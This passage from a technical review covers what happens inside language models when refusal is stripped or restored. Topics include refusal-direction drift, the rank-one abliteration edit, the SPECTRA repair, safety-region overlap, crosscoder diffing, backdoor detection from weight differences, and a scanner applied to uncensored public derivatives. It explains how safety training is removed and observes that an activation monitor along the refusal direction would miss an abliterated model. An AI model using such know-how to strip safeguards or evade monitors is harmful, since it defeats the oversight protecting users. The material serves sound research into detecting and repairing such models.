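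A cleaner test would train one derivative by reward, have it write answers to the harmful prompts, and train a second derivative to imitate those answers until its weights had moved equally far. If the second derivative kept its abilities, the losses in existing runs would be due to their example answers or the size of their steps. If it lost them, imitation itself would be the likelier cause. Until someone runs such a test, the broad drift is a finding about particular training runs, and the training part of the three-way division remains a hypothesis.

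### How far internal directions turn

Another way to describe drift is to refit a direction in the derivative and measure its angle from the original. Tian and colleagues did this for the direction from harmless to harmful requests. It turned by an average of 54.4 degrees (cosine 0.58) across their five models, and by 69 degrees (cosine 0.36) in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 96 requests for every version of a model, so the turn isn't just the result of sampling different prompts.

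Yet harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. In the three models tested, new probes trained on the derivatives' late layers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as in the originals. The information seems to have moved rather than disappeared. All the requests concerned computer security, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed on broad topic alone, though differences in vocabulary could still help it.

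The same team's evidence from single neurons is weaker. They picked the neurons that responded most distinctively to harmful requests in the original models, and found that between 44 and 55 per cent of them, depending on the model, were less active after harmful fine-tuning. If activity had changed at random, about half would have become less active, and picking neurons for their extreme responses makes a later drop even more likely.

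Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the change as training went on. They started from a refusal cone, the set of several directions that Wollschläger and colleagues showed can each control refusal, and refitted it at intervals while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Their drift score is

drift = 1 − (average cosine of the principal angles between the old and new subspaces)

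The principal angles come from pairing each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other. The score is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. During training, the cone turned steadily, activations on harmful requests moved out of the original cone, and compliance rose.

Asif and Amiri conclude that refusal weakens because this geometry is displaced. The matching curves are poor evidence for that, because anything that changes steadily during training will rise or fall along with compliance. A second experiment is better evidence. When they fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks with a penalty on movement within the refusal subspace, attacks succeeded about as rarely as against the original models. Holding the subspace still was apparently enough to protect refusal in that experiment, but this doesn't show that refusal is lost whenever the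 subspace turns.

### Similarity to the old direction and compliance

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the two go together. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Some runs used only the tasks. Others mixed in 500 further examples, most of them harmful requests. With these, the researchers either trained the model on ready-made replies (refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the rest), or trained it to match the original's predicted probabilities, or did both. They then refitted the refusal direction and compared it with the original's:

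| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: cosine | Llama: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and ready-made replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and matching the original | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

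In Mistral, training on the tasks alone turned the direction by about 43 degrees, and training on the tasks with ready-made replies added turned it by about 44. But one of the resulting models complied with 70 per cent of harmful requests and the other with 1 per cent. A large turn therefore shows that training changed something, but not whether the model became more or less willing to comply.

A small rotation of the direction isn't reliable evidence of unchanged behaviour either. The last two rows have cosines of 0.976 and 0.960 in Mistral, and the direction's length hardly changed in either, but harmful compliance stayed near the original model's level in one and fell to 7 per cent in the other. In Messenger's measurements of DarkIdol, the direction had also hardly moved, but the model complied with almost everything.

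The runs in the second row were not meant to remove refusal and used no harmful examples, but compliance rose in both models. Any derivative made by further training will contain some drift of this kind. A turn of 54 degrees after harmful fine-tuning therefore includes both the change that removed refusal and drift that any training would have caused. A derivative trained equally long on harmless data would be the natural control.

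### Writing the refusal direction back

If a derivative has lost refusal but kept most of what feeds into it, a small edit might bring refusal back. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, built such an edit, called SPECTRA. It changes a weight matrix W in the derivative to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The edit changes the layer's output from h to h + α(r · Πh)r, where r is the original model's refusal direction and α sets the strength. The matrix Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions the layer uses most on harmful prompts.

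Without Π, the edit is abliteration with the sign reversed, so it adds to the component along r in proportion to what the layer already writes. Π is meant to restrict the effect to harmful requests. The edit needs no training, but computing r requires the original model.

The edit is proportional to the existing signal, so it can only strengthen a signal that still exists. In a fully abliterated model, the edited matrices write nothing along r. Π keeps only directions in which the layer writes, so none of them has a component along r. The added term is therefore zero for every input, at any strength. This means SPECTRA can't repair a complete abliteration along the same direction, although Kabir and Tiganj's repair worked best on the abliterated derivative. Someone repairing an abliterated model would have to supply the missing signal from outside.

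Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it for medicine, law and finance. The Gemma finance model changed most. It complied with 21 per cent of plain harmful requests before the SPECTRA edit and none after, and its compliance with harmful questions about finance fell from 72 to 7 per cent.

The Llama fine-tunes had not complied with any plain harmful requests to begin with, so the test mainly measured their resistance to attacks. The success rate of automatically optimised attack prompts fell from 31 to 6 per cent in the medical model, but only from 62 to 47 per cent in the finance model. Nobody had deliberately stripped safety training from any of these models, and it is not yet known whether SPECTRA would work on a model fine-tuned to remove it.

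The side effects were small. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, false refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, whereas adding the refusal direction to the activations raised them by 94 points. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a stricter test.

The team also investigated why refusal had weakened in the medical Llama model. At the layer they edited, the output along the refusal direction on harmful requests was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. Almost all of the loss came from changes that earlier layers had made to this layer's inputs, rather than from its own weights. The edit therefore compensates for a weaker signal from earlier layers without undoing the change that caused it.

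Oddly, the direction taken from the original model worked better than the one refitted in the derivative. In a version of the edit without Π, the original's direction cut the success rate of the attack prompts from 31 to 4 per cent, while the derivative's cut it only to 25 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues attribute this difference to the last token of the prompt, where an edit along the original's direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones much more sharply. But their selection procedure had taken the two directions from different token positions, and the original's came from that last token, so its advantage may come from the position rather than from the original model.

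A model can also begin a refusal and still go on to comply. Tian and colleagues found 32 requests for which a model, after harmful fine-tuning on coding data, had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal. Of these, 22 still led to harmful content later in the response. Their method, SafeHold, protects refusal during harmful fine-tuning by training on eight fixed harmful prompts alongside the user's data. When it kept the opening probabilities close to the original model's and taught only the first word of the refusal, harmful compliance averaged 62 per cent. Teaching the whole refusal reduced this to 23 per cent.

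### Dormant structure or a new switch

A repair that restores refusal may have reactivated structure that the stripped model still contained, or it may have created a new way of refusing. We can't tell which from the return of refusal alone, because post-training can teach refusal even to a base model that never had it.

Kabir and Tiganj's repair copied the original model's activation along the refusal direction separately for each prompt. That activation already reflects whether the original model detected harm in the prompt, so a derivative could pass their test without detecting harm itself, as long as its later layers still responded to the direction. The evidence therefore shows only that the abliterated models retain the last step, from signal to refusal.

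SPECTRA brings in less outside information because it uses the same direction and strength for every prompt, so any difference in how the derivative treats harmful and harmless requests has to come from its own activations. Its low rate of false refusals is therefore decent evidence that those fine-tunes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and still had a weakened but working link to refusal. The reflection prompt also puts the same words in front of every request, but those words explicitly mention refusal, so the evidence would be stronger if the derivative still answered harmless requests with the prompt in place.

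If a repair restores the old mechanism, the old mistakes should come back too. The original Llama-3-8B in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study was overcautious, refusing 72 per cent of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. After training on the tasks alone, it refused 11 per cent. The researchers then applied an existing repair that projects weight changes onto the directions in which the chat model differs from its base model. Harmful compliance fell from 38 to 20 per cent, and refusals of the harmless requests rose to 44 per cent. Both figures moved part of the way back towards the original's, as expected if some of the old mechanism had returned. The same repair did nothing useful for Mistral at the same setting.

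Supplying ready-made refusals during training had a different result. On an easier set of harmless requests, the original Llama refused 5 per cent and the derivative 25 per cent, so the training overshot the original's refusal rate. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained Llama also overshot the original after a little more training, which rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do something. It had played along with 97 per cent of questions about things that don't exist, and now did so with 2 per cent, well below the original's 16 per cent, but its compliance with harmful requests barely fell.

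Ablation gives the most direct evidence of a new refusal mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado refitted the refusal direction in each derivative and removed it while the model ran. This eliminated 69 per cent of refusals in the original Llama and 71 per cent in the derivative trained to match the original's probabilities. In the derivative trained on ready-made replies, it eliminated only 6 per cent, and the figure was about the same in three repeated runs. That derivative refused every harmful test request before the ablation, and the direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but refusal depended on it less than in the original.

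Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they tested only one direction at one fixed layer, so refusal may depend on another direction or layer. Refusal may also have become strong enough to persist without that direction's contribution. For example, if a model refuses whenever the contributions to refusal total more than 6, removing a contribution of 3 from a total of 8 makes it comply. If training has raised the total to 15, the model still refuses after the same removal. Mistral and Gemma showed the same contrast between the two kinds of training, though it was less sharp in Mistral.

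The question is open for derivatives stripped by imitation. Their later layers hardly responded to the old direction, but a written instruction more than halved the excess harmfulness of one of the two models, and newly trained probes still detected harmfulness in similar derivatives. One possible test is to refit a direction in such a model, strengthen it and count how many of the original's individual refusals return, including the mistaken ones. If the mistaken refusals returned too, that would suggest the original mechanism had survived, because a new one would have no particular reason to reproduce them.

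## What do weight differences and feature dictionaries show?

Refitting a refusal direction, or patching it back into a derivative, tests a direction that researchers chose in advance. They can also subtract one model's weights from another's, or learn a dictionary of features from both models' activations, to look for changes that nobody thought to test for. Most of the evidence from these methods comes from safety training itself and from fine-tunes that taught a model some narrow, odd behaviour, so conclusions about uncensored derivatives are partly inference.

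### The rank and size of an edit

Abliteration replaces W with (I − r rᵀ)W, so the weight difference is

ΔW = −r (rᵀW)

Because rᵀW is a single row of numbers, every column of ΔW is a multiple of r. ΔW therefore has rank one, and its output is a multiple of r for any input.

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its norm, as in the formula for CKA. If W spreads its output evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along r accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared norm, so the edit changes W by 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6 per cent. Some matrices may write more than average along the refusal direction, because it isn't random. If a matrix had ten times the average share along r, the edit would change it by 4.9 per cent.

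Full fine-tuning can change all 4,096 directions. An adapter can change only as many as its trainer chooses, often between 8 and 64.

A low-rank change can still have a large effect. If a fine-tune changed W by 1.6 per cent of its norm, as abliteration does, but spread the change evenly across all 4,096 directions, the most it could change the output for an input of a given length would be 1/64 of the most that abliteration can. Abliteration concentrates the whole change on a single direction, r, which the model writes along in response to harmful requests. If a layer's output for a harmful request has length 10 and a component of 5 along r, the edit changes that output by half its length. For a harmless request that produces an output of the same length with a component of 0.2, the change is 2 per cent.

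The effect also adds up across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 64 matrices write to the residual stream, two in each layer. If each writes 0.5 along r, abliteration removes 32 in total. Sixty-four changes of the same size in unrelated directions would add up to a length of only about 4, because they would mostly not reinforce one another.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, provide evidence that the leading directions of a weight difference correspond to behaviour. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and kept the 20 largest pieces from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. They tested this on nine set-ups with backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Unusual activations along these directions revealed 93 to 100 per cent of the uses of the trigger, with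 false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. In one model, a single direction from an early layer distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

For an abliterated model, the decomposition has only one piece, apart from a little noise added by rounding the edited weights for storage. The output direction of that piece is r, so anyone with both sets of weights can recover the refusal direction without running any prompts. A monitor can watch for the signal that a backdoor adds, but watching an abliterated model's activations along r would detect nothing, because a complete edit removes the component in that direction.

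### What safety training changed

If safety training made only a small, separable change to the weights, undoing it could leave the rest of the model intact. Three studies from 2024 supported this idea, mostly in small or older models, but later work has complicated it.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input paired operations with symbols to apply them to, and whether an input was safe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They then safety-trained the models to answer unsafe inputs with a null token, and examined how this changed the weights of the MLPs (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) in the last two layers.

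The weight difference responded to unsafe inputs but hardly to safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the earlier weights barely wrote to (the null space of the transposed matrix). Safety training had therefore given the model a new output for unsafe inputs, and the activations for those inputs formed a separate cluster. When the researchers scaled the weight difference up or down, behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Scaling it beyond its trained size made the weakest of their safety-trained models more resistant to jailbreaks.

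The null-space result should be compared with chance. The first matrix of a standard MLP has four times as many outputs as inputs, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output space. A random direction would have √0.75, or about 87 per cent, of its length outside that span. Jain and colleagues found that changes from ordinary fine-tuning lay less in these unused directions than changes from safety training, so the shape of the matrix doesn't explain the whole effect. They also found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but they compared base models with chat models there, which differ by all of post-training and not just safety training.

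In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama-2 chat models. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much worse the model's predictions would be without that weight. They then selected weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing about 3 per cent of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests. In a similar analysis of directions, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 per cent, was enough.

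Wei and colleagues counted an edit as preserving a model's other abilities if average accuracy on six tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent originally. Random guessing would score about 37.5 per cent, so a model at the threshold has lost roughly two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. But one edit that removed only six ranks led the 7-billion-parameter model to comply with 71 per cent of harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58 per cent.

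When the researchers removed only the most important rank for refusals without first separating safety from general ability, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, no better than guessing. This is probably because the direction a layer uses most while the model writes a refusal is largely one it needs for writing any text. Abliteration avoids much of this problem because it uses a difference of means, which subtracts what harmful and harmless prompts have in common.

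Information about harm was far more widespread than the weights needed for refusal. Linear classifiers trained on single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, detected harm with more than 95 per cent accuracy for over half of the heads. Yet removing the most accurate heads stopped refusals less effectively than removing the selected weights. A model could therefore lose the small part that refusal depends on and keep many copies of the information that a request is harmful.

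Refusal can also disappear while the selected weights stay unchanged. Wei and colleagues froze different shares of the safety-critical weights, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, which weakened its refusals. With 100 training examples, the model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests when none of these weights were frozen and 89 per cent when about two-thirds were. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Abliteration, by contrast, disables the existing route.

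### Bypassed capabilities

The third study from 2024 concerned toxic language rather than refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer non-toxic continuations of text. They found that this training left the parts of the model that promote toxic words almost unchanged.

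An MLP's output can be written as a sum over its neurons:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i has a vector kᵢ that determines which inputs x activate it and a vector vᵢ that it adds to the residual stream when active. The function σ keeps the activation mᵢ near zero unless the dot product of kᵢ and x is large enough. Lee and colleagues identified neurons whose vᵢ promoted insults and obscenities. After training, these vectors remained, but the neurons were less active because small changes throughout the model had moved x away from the region that activates them. The researchers could reactivate the neurons and bring back the toxic language.

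Every parameter vector had a cosine above 0.99 with its earlier version, but cosines this high are compatible with a complete change of behaviour. Under the even-spread assumption above, an abliterated matrix would have a cosine of 0.9999 with the original. A cosine of 0.99 between two matrices of equal norm allows a difference of 14 per cent of that norm, nine times as large as the abliteration edit.

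Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to the activations they had after training and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reproduced 24 per cent of the fall in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, and only about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity.

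Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups and found that changing all four together roughly matched or exceeded the effect of training. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because they left out neurons whose shifts increased toxicity. But their finding that the most toxic neurons contributed little doesn't depend on that choice. Training still appears to bypass the capability rather than erase it, though through thousands of small adjustments and not by switching off a few neurons.

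### Do safety regions exist?

Estimates like Wei and colleagues' 3 per cent encouraged the idea that a model has a safety region, a fixed set of weights responsible for safe behaviour. If so, different collections of harmful requests should identify the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods, each with ten datasets. They divided the number of components that all ten regions shared by the number that appeared in any of them, so a perfect match would score 1:

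| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after removing components important for general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP (Wei and colleagues' main method) | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in adapters | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They could not reproduce the fourth method, which selects whole layers. (SNIP and Wanda, which come from the same study, count as one method.) They conclude that current techniques don't find a stable safety region and that one may not exist.

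The scores are low partly because a weight must appear in all ten regions to count as shared. Suppose the regions are the same size and share a common core, and each weight outside the core appears in only one region. If the core makes up 80 per cent of each region, the overlap is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.29. The same overlap could come from a smaller core, since weights outside it may appear in several regions, but it still implies that at least 31 per cent of each region is common to all ten. Ten random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have essentially no weights in common.

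The methods find consistent regions, but the boundaries of those regions depend on the data. In one test with SafeNeuron, nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. Adding the tenth last cut the overlap between the identified regions by 23.7 per cent, whereas adding one of the nine last cut it by 3.3 per cent. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets about similar kinds of harm also tended to identify more similar regions.

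Two edits could also remove quite different weights that serve the same function. Both would stop the model refusing if each broke the same chain of computation at a different point. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, but their results mean that checking one published list of weights isn't enough to tell whether a derivative kept its safety mechanism.

### How a feature dictionary works

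Weight differences show where two models differ but not what the difference means. A sparse autoencoder is meant to describe activations in terms of recognisable features. It is based on the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. These directions can still be separated because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

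For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary might contain 131,072 features. Training works as follows:

1. Take the activation x at one token and compute a score for every feature, using a learned detector vector for each.
2. Keep the highest scores, perhaps 100 of them, and set the rest to zero. Call the result z.
3. Multiply each feature's score by its decoder vector, the direction it stands for, and add up the results to get a reconstruction of x.
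4. Adjust the detectors and decoder vectors to make the reconstruction closer to x, and repeat for millions of tokens.

Training produces features without labels, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. They can then test the guess by steering, which means adding the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, and seeing how the model's answers change.

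Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because they may divide the same concepts differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the original's and the derivative's activations on the same text, combines them into a single list of scores z, and reconstructs each model's activations with separate decoder vectors. Each feature then has a vector a in the original and a vector b in the derivative. Researchers compare their lengths with the relative decoder norm:

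R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 suggests that only the original has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the derivative does.

### Features that only look exclusive

Early crosscoders were often misleading about which features were exclusive to one model. They used a penalty on each feature's score multiplied by the lengths of its two vectors, rather than keeping a fixed number of scores. This penalty can produce two errors.

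The penalty can shrink a weak feature to zero. Suppose a feature has a score of 1 and a true strength of s in one of the models. Training sets the vector's length β to minimise (s − β)² + λβ, where λ is the size of the penalty. The best β is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a feature with strength 5 in the original and 0.8 in the derivative gets lengths of 4 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, and the derivative appears to have lost the feature completely.

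The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with two vectors of length 4 adds λ × 8 to the penalty, and two exclusive features with one of these vectors each add the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. Keeping a fixed number of scores does favor it, because a shared feature uses one score and two exclusive features use two. This rule also avoids the shrinkage, and Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) use it for both reasons in *Delta-Crosscoder*.

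Another correction, latent scaling, checks each feature after the dictionary is trained. It removes the feature from the reconstruction and measures, separately in each model, how much of that feature is needed to explain what the rest of the dictionary misses. A feature that looked exclusive to one model may turn out to be needed in both.

Limiting the number of active features biases the crosscoder in the other direction, towards features that help reconstruct both models, because it has to reconstruct both with the same few features. A change that affects only a small share of the text may never get a feature of its own. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address this by reserving some features for each model and preventing them from contributing to the other's reconstruction.

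They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives, including shared concepts that the method labelled exclusive. They argue that the extra false positives are worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. False positives are a bigger problem when measuring how much structure survived, because each one makes the two models look more different than they are.

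Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature supposedly exclusive to one model into the other, then steered both models and asked a language model how similar the effects were. Many of the features that an ordinary crosscoder ranked as most exclusive had the same effect in both models. A feature with an extreme relative decoder norm is therefore worth testing, but the norm alone does not prove that the other model lacks the feature.

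### What crosscoders found in models trained towards harm

Delta-Crosscoder is designed for cases where fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. It reserves 80 per cent of its dictionary for features that may differ between the original and fine-tuned models, and trains them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Some of its training text is answers written by each model, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often.

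Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a fondness for cats. They counted a success when steering and the most strongly activating passages both linked a feature to the peculiarity. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five. (The paper gives both numbers for one version.)

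The team also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the relative decoder norms lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no differences where none existed. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder control, because it would change activations without introducing anything worth finding. The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it defines a false positive as a method finding nothing useful in a model, which is a miss. Of the three features the team examined in each model, usually only the top one had a systematic effect.

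The most relevant cases are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This training makes models behave badly on unrelated topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Delta-Crosscoder found two important features in these models. Adding the first made harmful advice more common, even in the original model, which didn't normally give any. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful advice, but the effect was weaker than that of adding it.

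The second feature was most active on harmful requests followed by refusals. Adding it made both the original and the fine-tuned model refuse harmless questions, while subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. Training on bad advice had changed how the model used a refusal feature without removing it, and the later layers of both models still responded to that feature. Kabir and Tiganj found something similar in reward-trained derivatives, which still produced much of the original's refusal signal. But the bad-advice training didn't specifically target refusal, and a fine-tune that does might damage the feature more.

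Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, came closer to that case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples of absolute obedience, none explicitly toxic, which made it highly compliant with harmful requests. They then trained a crosscoder on ordinary conversations and used latent scaling to find features that had become stronger. To score the method, they checked how well these features matched descriptions of the fine-tuned model's harmful behaviour. They reported 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.7 per cent for random choices and 37.1 per cent for guesses by GPT-4o.

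The paper also reports perfect precision, meaning that none of the method's positive answers was wrong. However, the reported scores are consistent only if the test contained no negative cases. In that case, no positive answer could be wrong, and a method that always answered yes would be 100 per cent accurate. In a second experiment, on a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, the crosscoder scored 92.9 per cent and GPT-4o's guesses scored 94.1 per cent. The results suggest that features related to harmful content became stronger in the obedient model, but they don't show how much of its refusal mechanism survived.

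### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler method can also reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated these averages into words associated with them in the model. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about cakes, it produced recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

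One study examined 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent had to work out what each fine-tune was for, using the activation-difference results and up to five prompts to the models. It identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. Six of the fine-tunes were trained on harmful advice, and in three of these the activation differences alone revealed the training topic or the bad behaviour.

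Minder and colleagues think these traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

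Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. General chat training left few traces or none. Narrow fine-tunes may therefore exaggerate how easy it is to see what training changed.

If the same explanation applies, training a derivative on a few hundred harmful answers about one subject should leave a strong trace. Mixing the harmful answers with a large set of ordinary conversations should weaken that trace, even if the derivative complies just as often. A faint trace would then show that the training data were varied, not that refusal survived.

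### What a dictionary might show after abliteration

None of these dictionary studies includes an abliterated model, but the algebra of the edit gives some predictions. If earlier layers have changed nothing else, the abliterated model's activations at the point of the edit are the original's with the component along r removed. The average difference over ordinary text is then a multiple of r. The method that revealed training on cakes should therefore point to refusal, provided that the original's average activation on such text has a noticeable component along r. The trace would come from the edit itself, since there are no training data.

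A crosscoder should show every feature losing the part of its vector that lies along r. If a feature's vector a has a cosine of c with r, its vector b in the derivative has a length of √(1 − c²) times the original's. The relative decoder norm is then 1 / (1 + √(1 − c²)):

| Cosine between the feature and r | Length left in the derivative | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 0.51 |
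| 0.50 | 87% | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

A feature with a cosine of 0.8 would lose almost two-thirds of its squared length, but its relative decoder norm would still be closer to that of a shared feature than an exclusive one. Unless the dictionary contains a feature that points almost exactly along r, a search for features exclusive to the original could find none, even if the edited model no longer refuses at all. The angle between a and b would be a more sensitive measure. For the feature with a cosine of 0.8, the two vectors would be 53 degrees apart, and every feature the edit changed would show the same shift along r.

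## What do uncensored models from public repositories look like inside?

The algebra of abliteration predicts what a clean edit of a known model should look like. Models in public repositories are messier, because uploaders may combine methods or leave them undocumented. Three studies measured such models as uploaded. The largest includes 57 stripped models, a small sample of the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs counted.

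### One scanner and fourteen models

Messenger tested a scanner for altered safety training on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven are chat models as their developers released them, two are Llama base models, two are abliterated and three are labeled "uncensored".

The scanner measures separation for three concepts: harmful content, resistance to prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and refusal. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated "critical" below 2.0. An optional second check compares the model with a trusted reference. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between the two models' directions and a change in separation of less than 20 per cent.

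Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and searched the start of each reply for refusal phrases. These are the results for the derivatives and their references:

| Model | Separation on harmful content (95% interval) | Cosine with reference | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 (4.03–10.30) | reference | 57% |
| Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 (1.82–5.27) | 0.55 | 93% |
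| DarkIdol (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.45 (2.36–6.08) | not reported | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.66 (2.91–7.21) | reference | 5% |
| Abliterated Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 (2.53–6.61) | 0.83 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | not reported | reference | not reported |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama-3-8B) | 1.32 (1.22–4.08) | 0.38 | 95% |

The compliance figures are rough, since each request accounts for 5 percentage points. The original Llama's 57 per cent is also suspiciously high, because the same model refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests in Reblitz-Richardson's test. The requests may have been milder, or the phrase search may have missed some refusals.

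Messenger sorts the modified models into four classes:

- No safety structure: the separation is below about 1.5, as in Dolphin and the Llama base models.
- Reduced and rotated: the separation shrinks and the direction turns, as in the abliterated Llama.
- Rotated only: the direction turns but the separation stays, as in the abliterated Gemma.
- Apparently unchanged: both stay the same but the model complies, as in DarkIdol.

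This weakens an earlier, simpler claim. In April 2026, Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) announced the scanner and stated that the structure collapses when someone removes safety training by fine-tuning, abliteration or training on unfiltered data. A preprint from the same month, *AMS* (2026), reported that DarkIdol had unexpectedly passed, and suggested that either its label was wrong or its maker had used a technique that left the geometry intact. The behavioural test has since ruled out a wrong label.

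Across all 14 models, separation and compliance have a correlation of −0.55, so separation accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in compliance. Their rank correlation is −0.42, which is not statistically significant.

### Do the four classes hold up?

Three of the four classes have only one modified model each, and the measurements are noisy. The interval for the abliterated Llama runs from "critical" to "pass" and overlaps the original's. Of the 42 intervals in the study (14 models with three concepts each), 26 cross the pass mark. Scoring the same 16 pairs that were used to set the direction also biases the results upward. This bias is probably small in the Llama base models, whose total separation is only 0.5 to 0.7, but it could be larger in models with more varied activations.

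Messenger set the cut-offs using the same 14 models. Grades matched the models' categories in 10 of 14 cases when each model's cut-offs were computed from the other 13. Grading every model as a pass would have matched 7. One of the mismatches is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95 per cent of the harmful requests. Its developer released it that way, so a low separation doesn't show that anyone removed a model's safety training.

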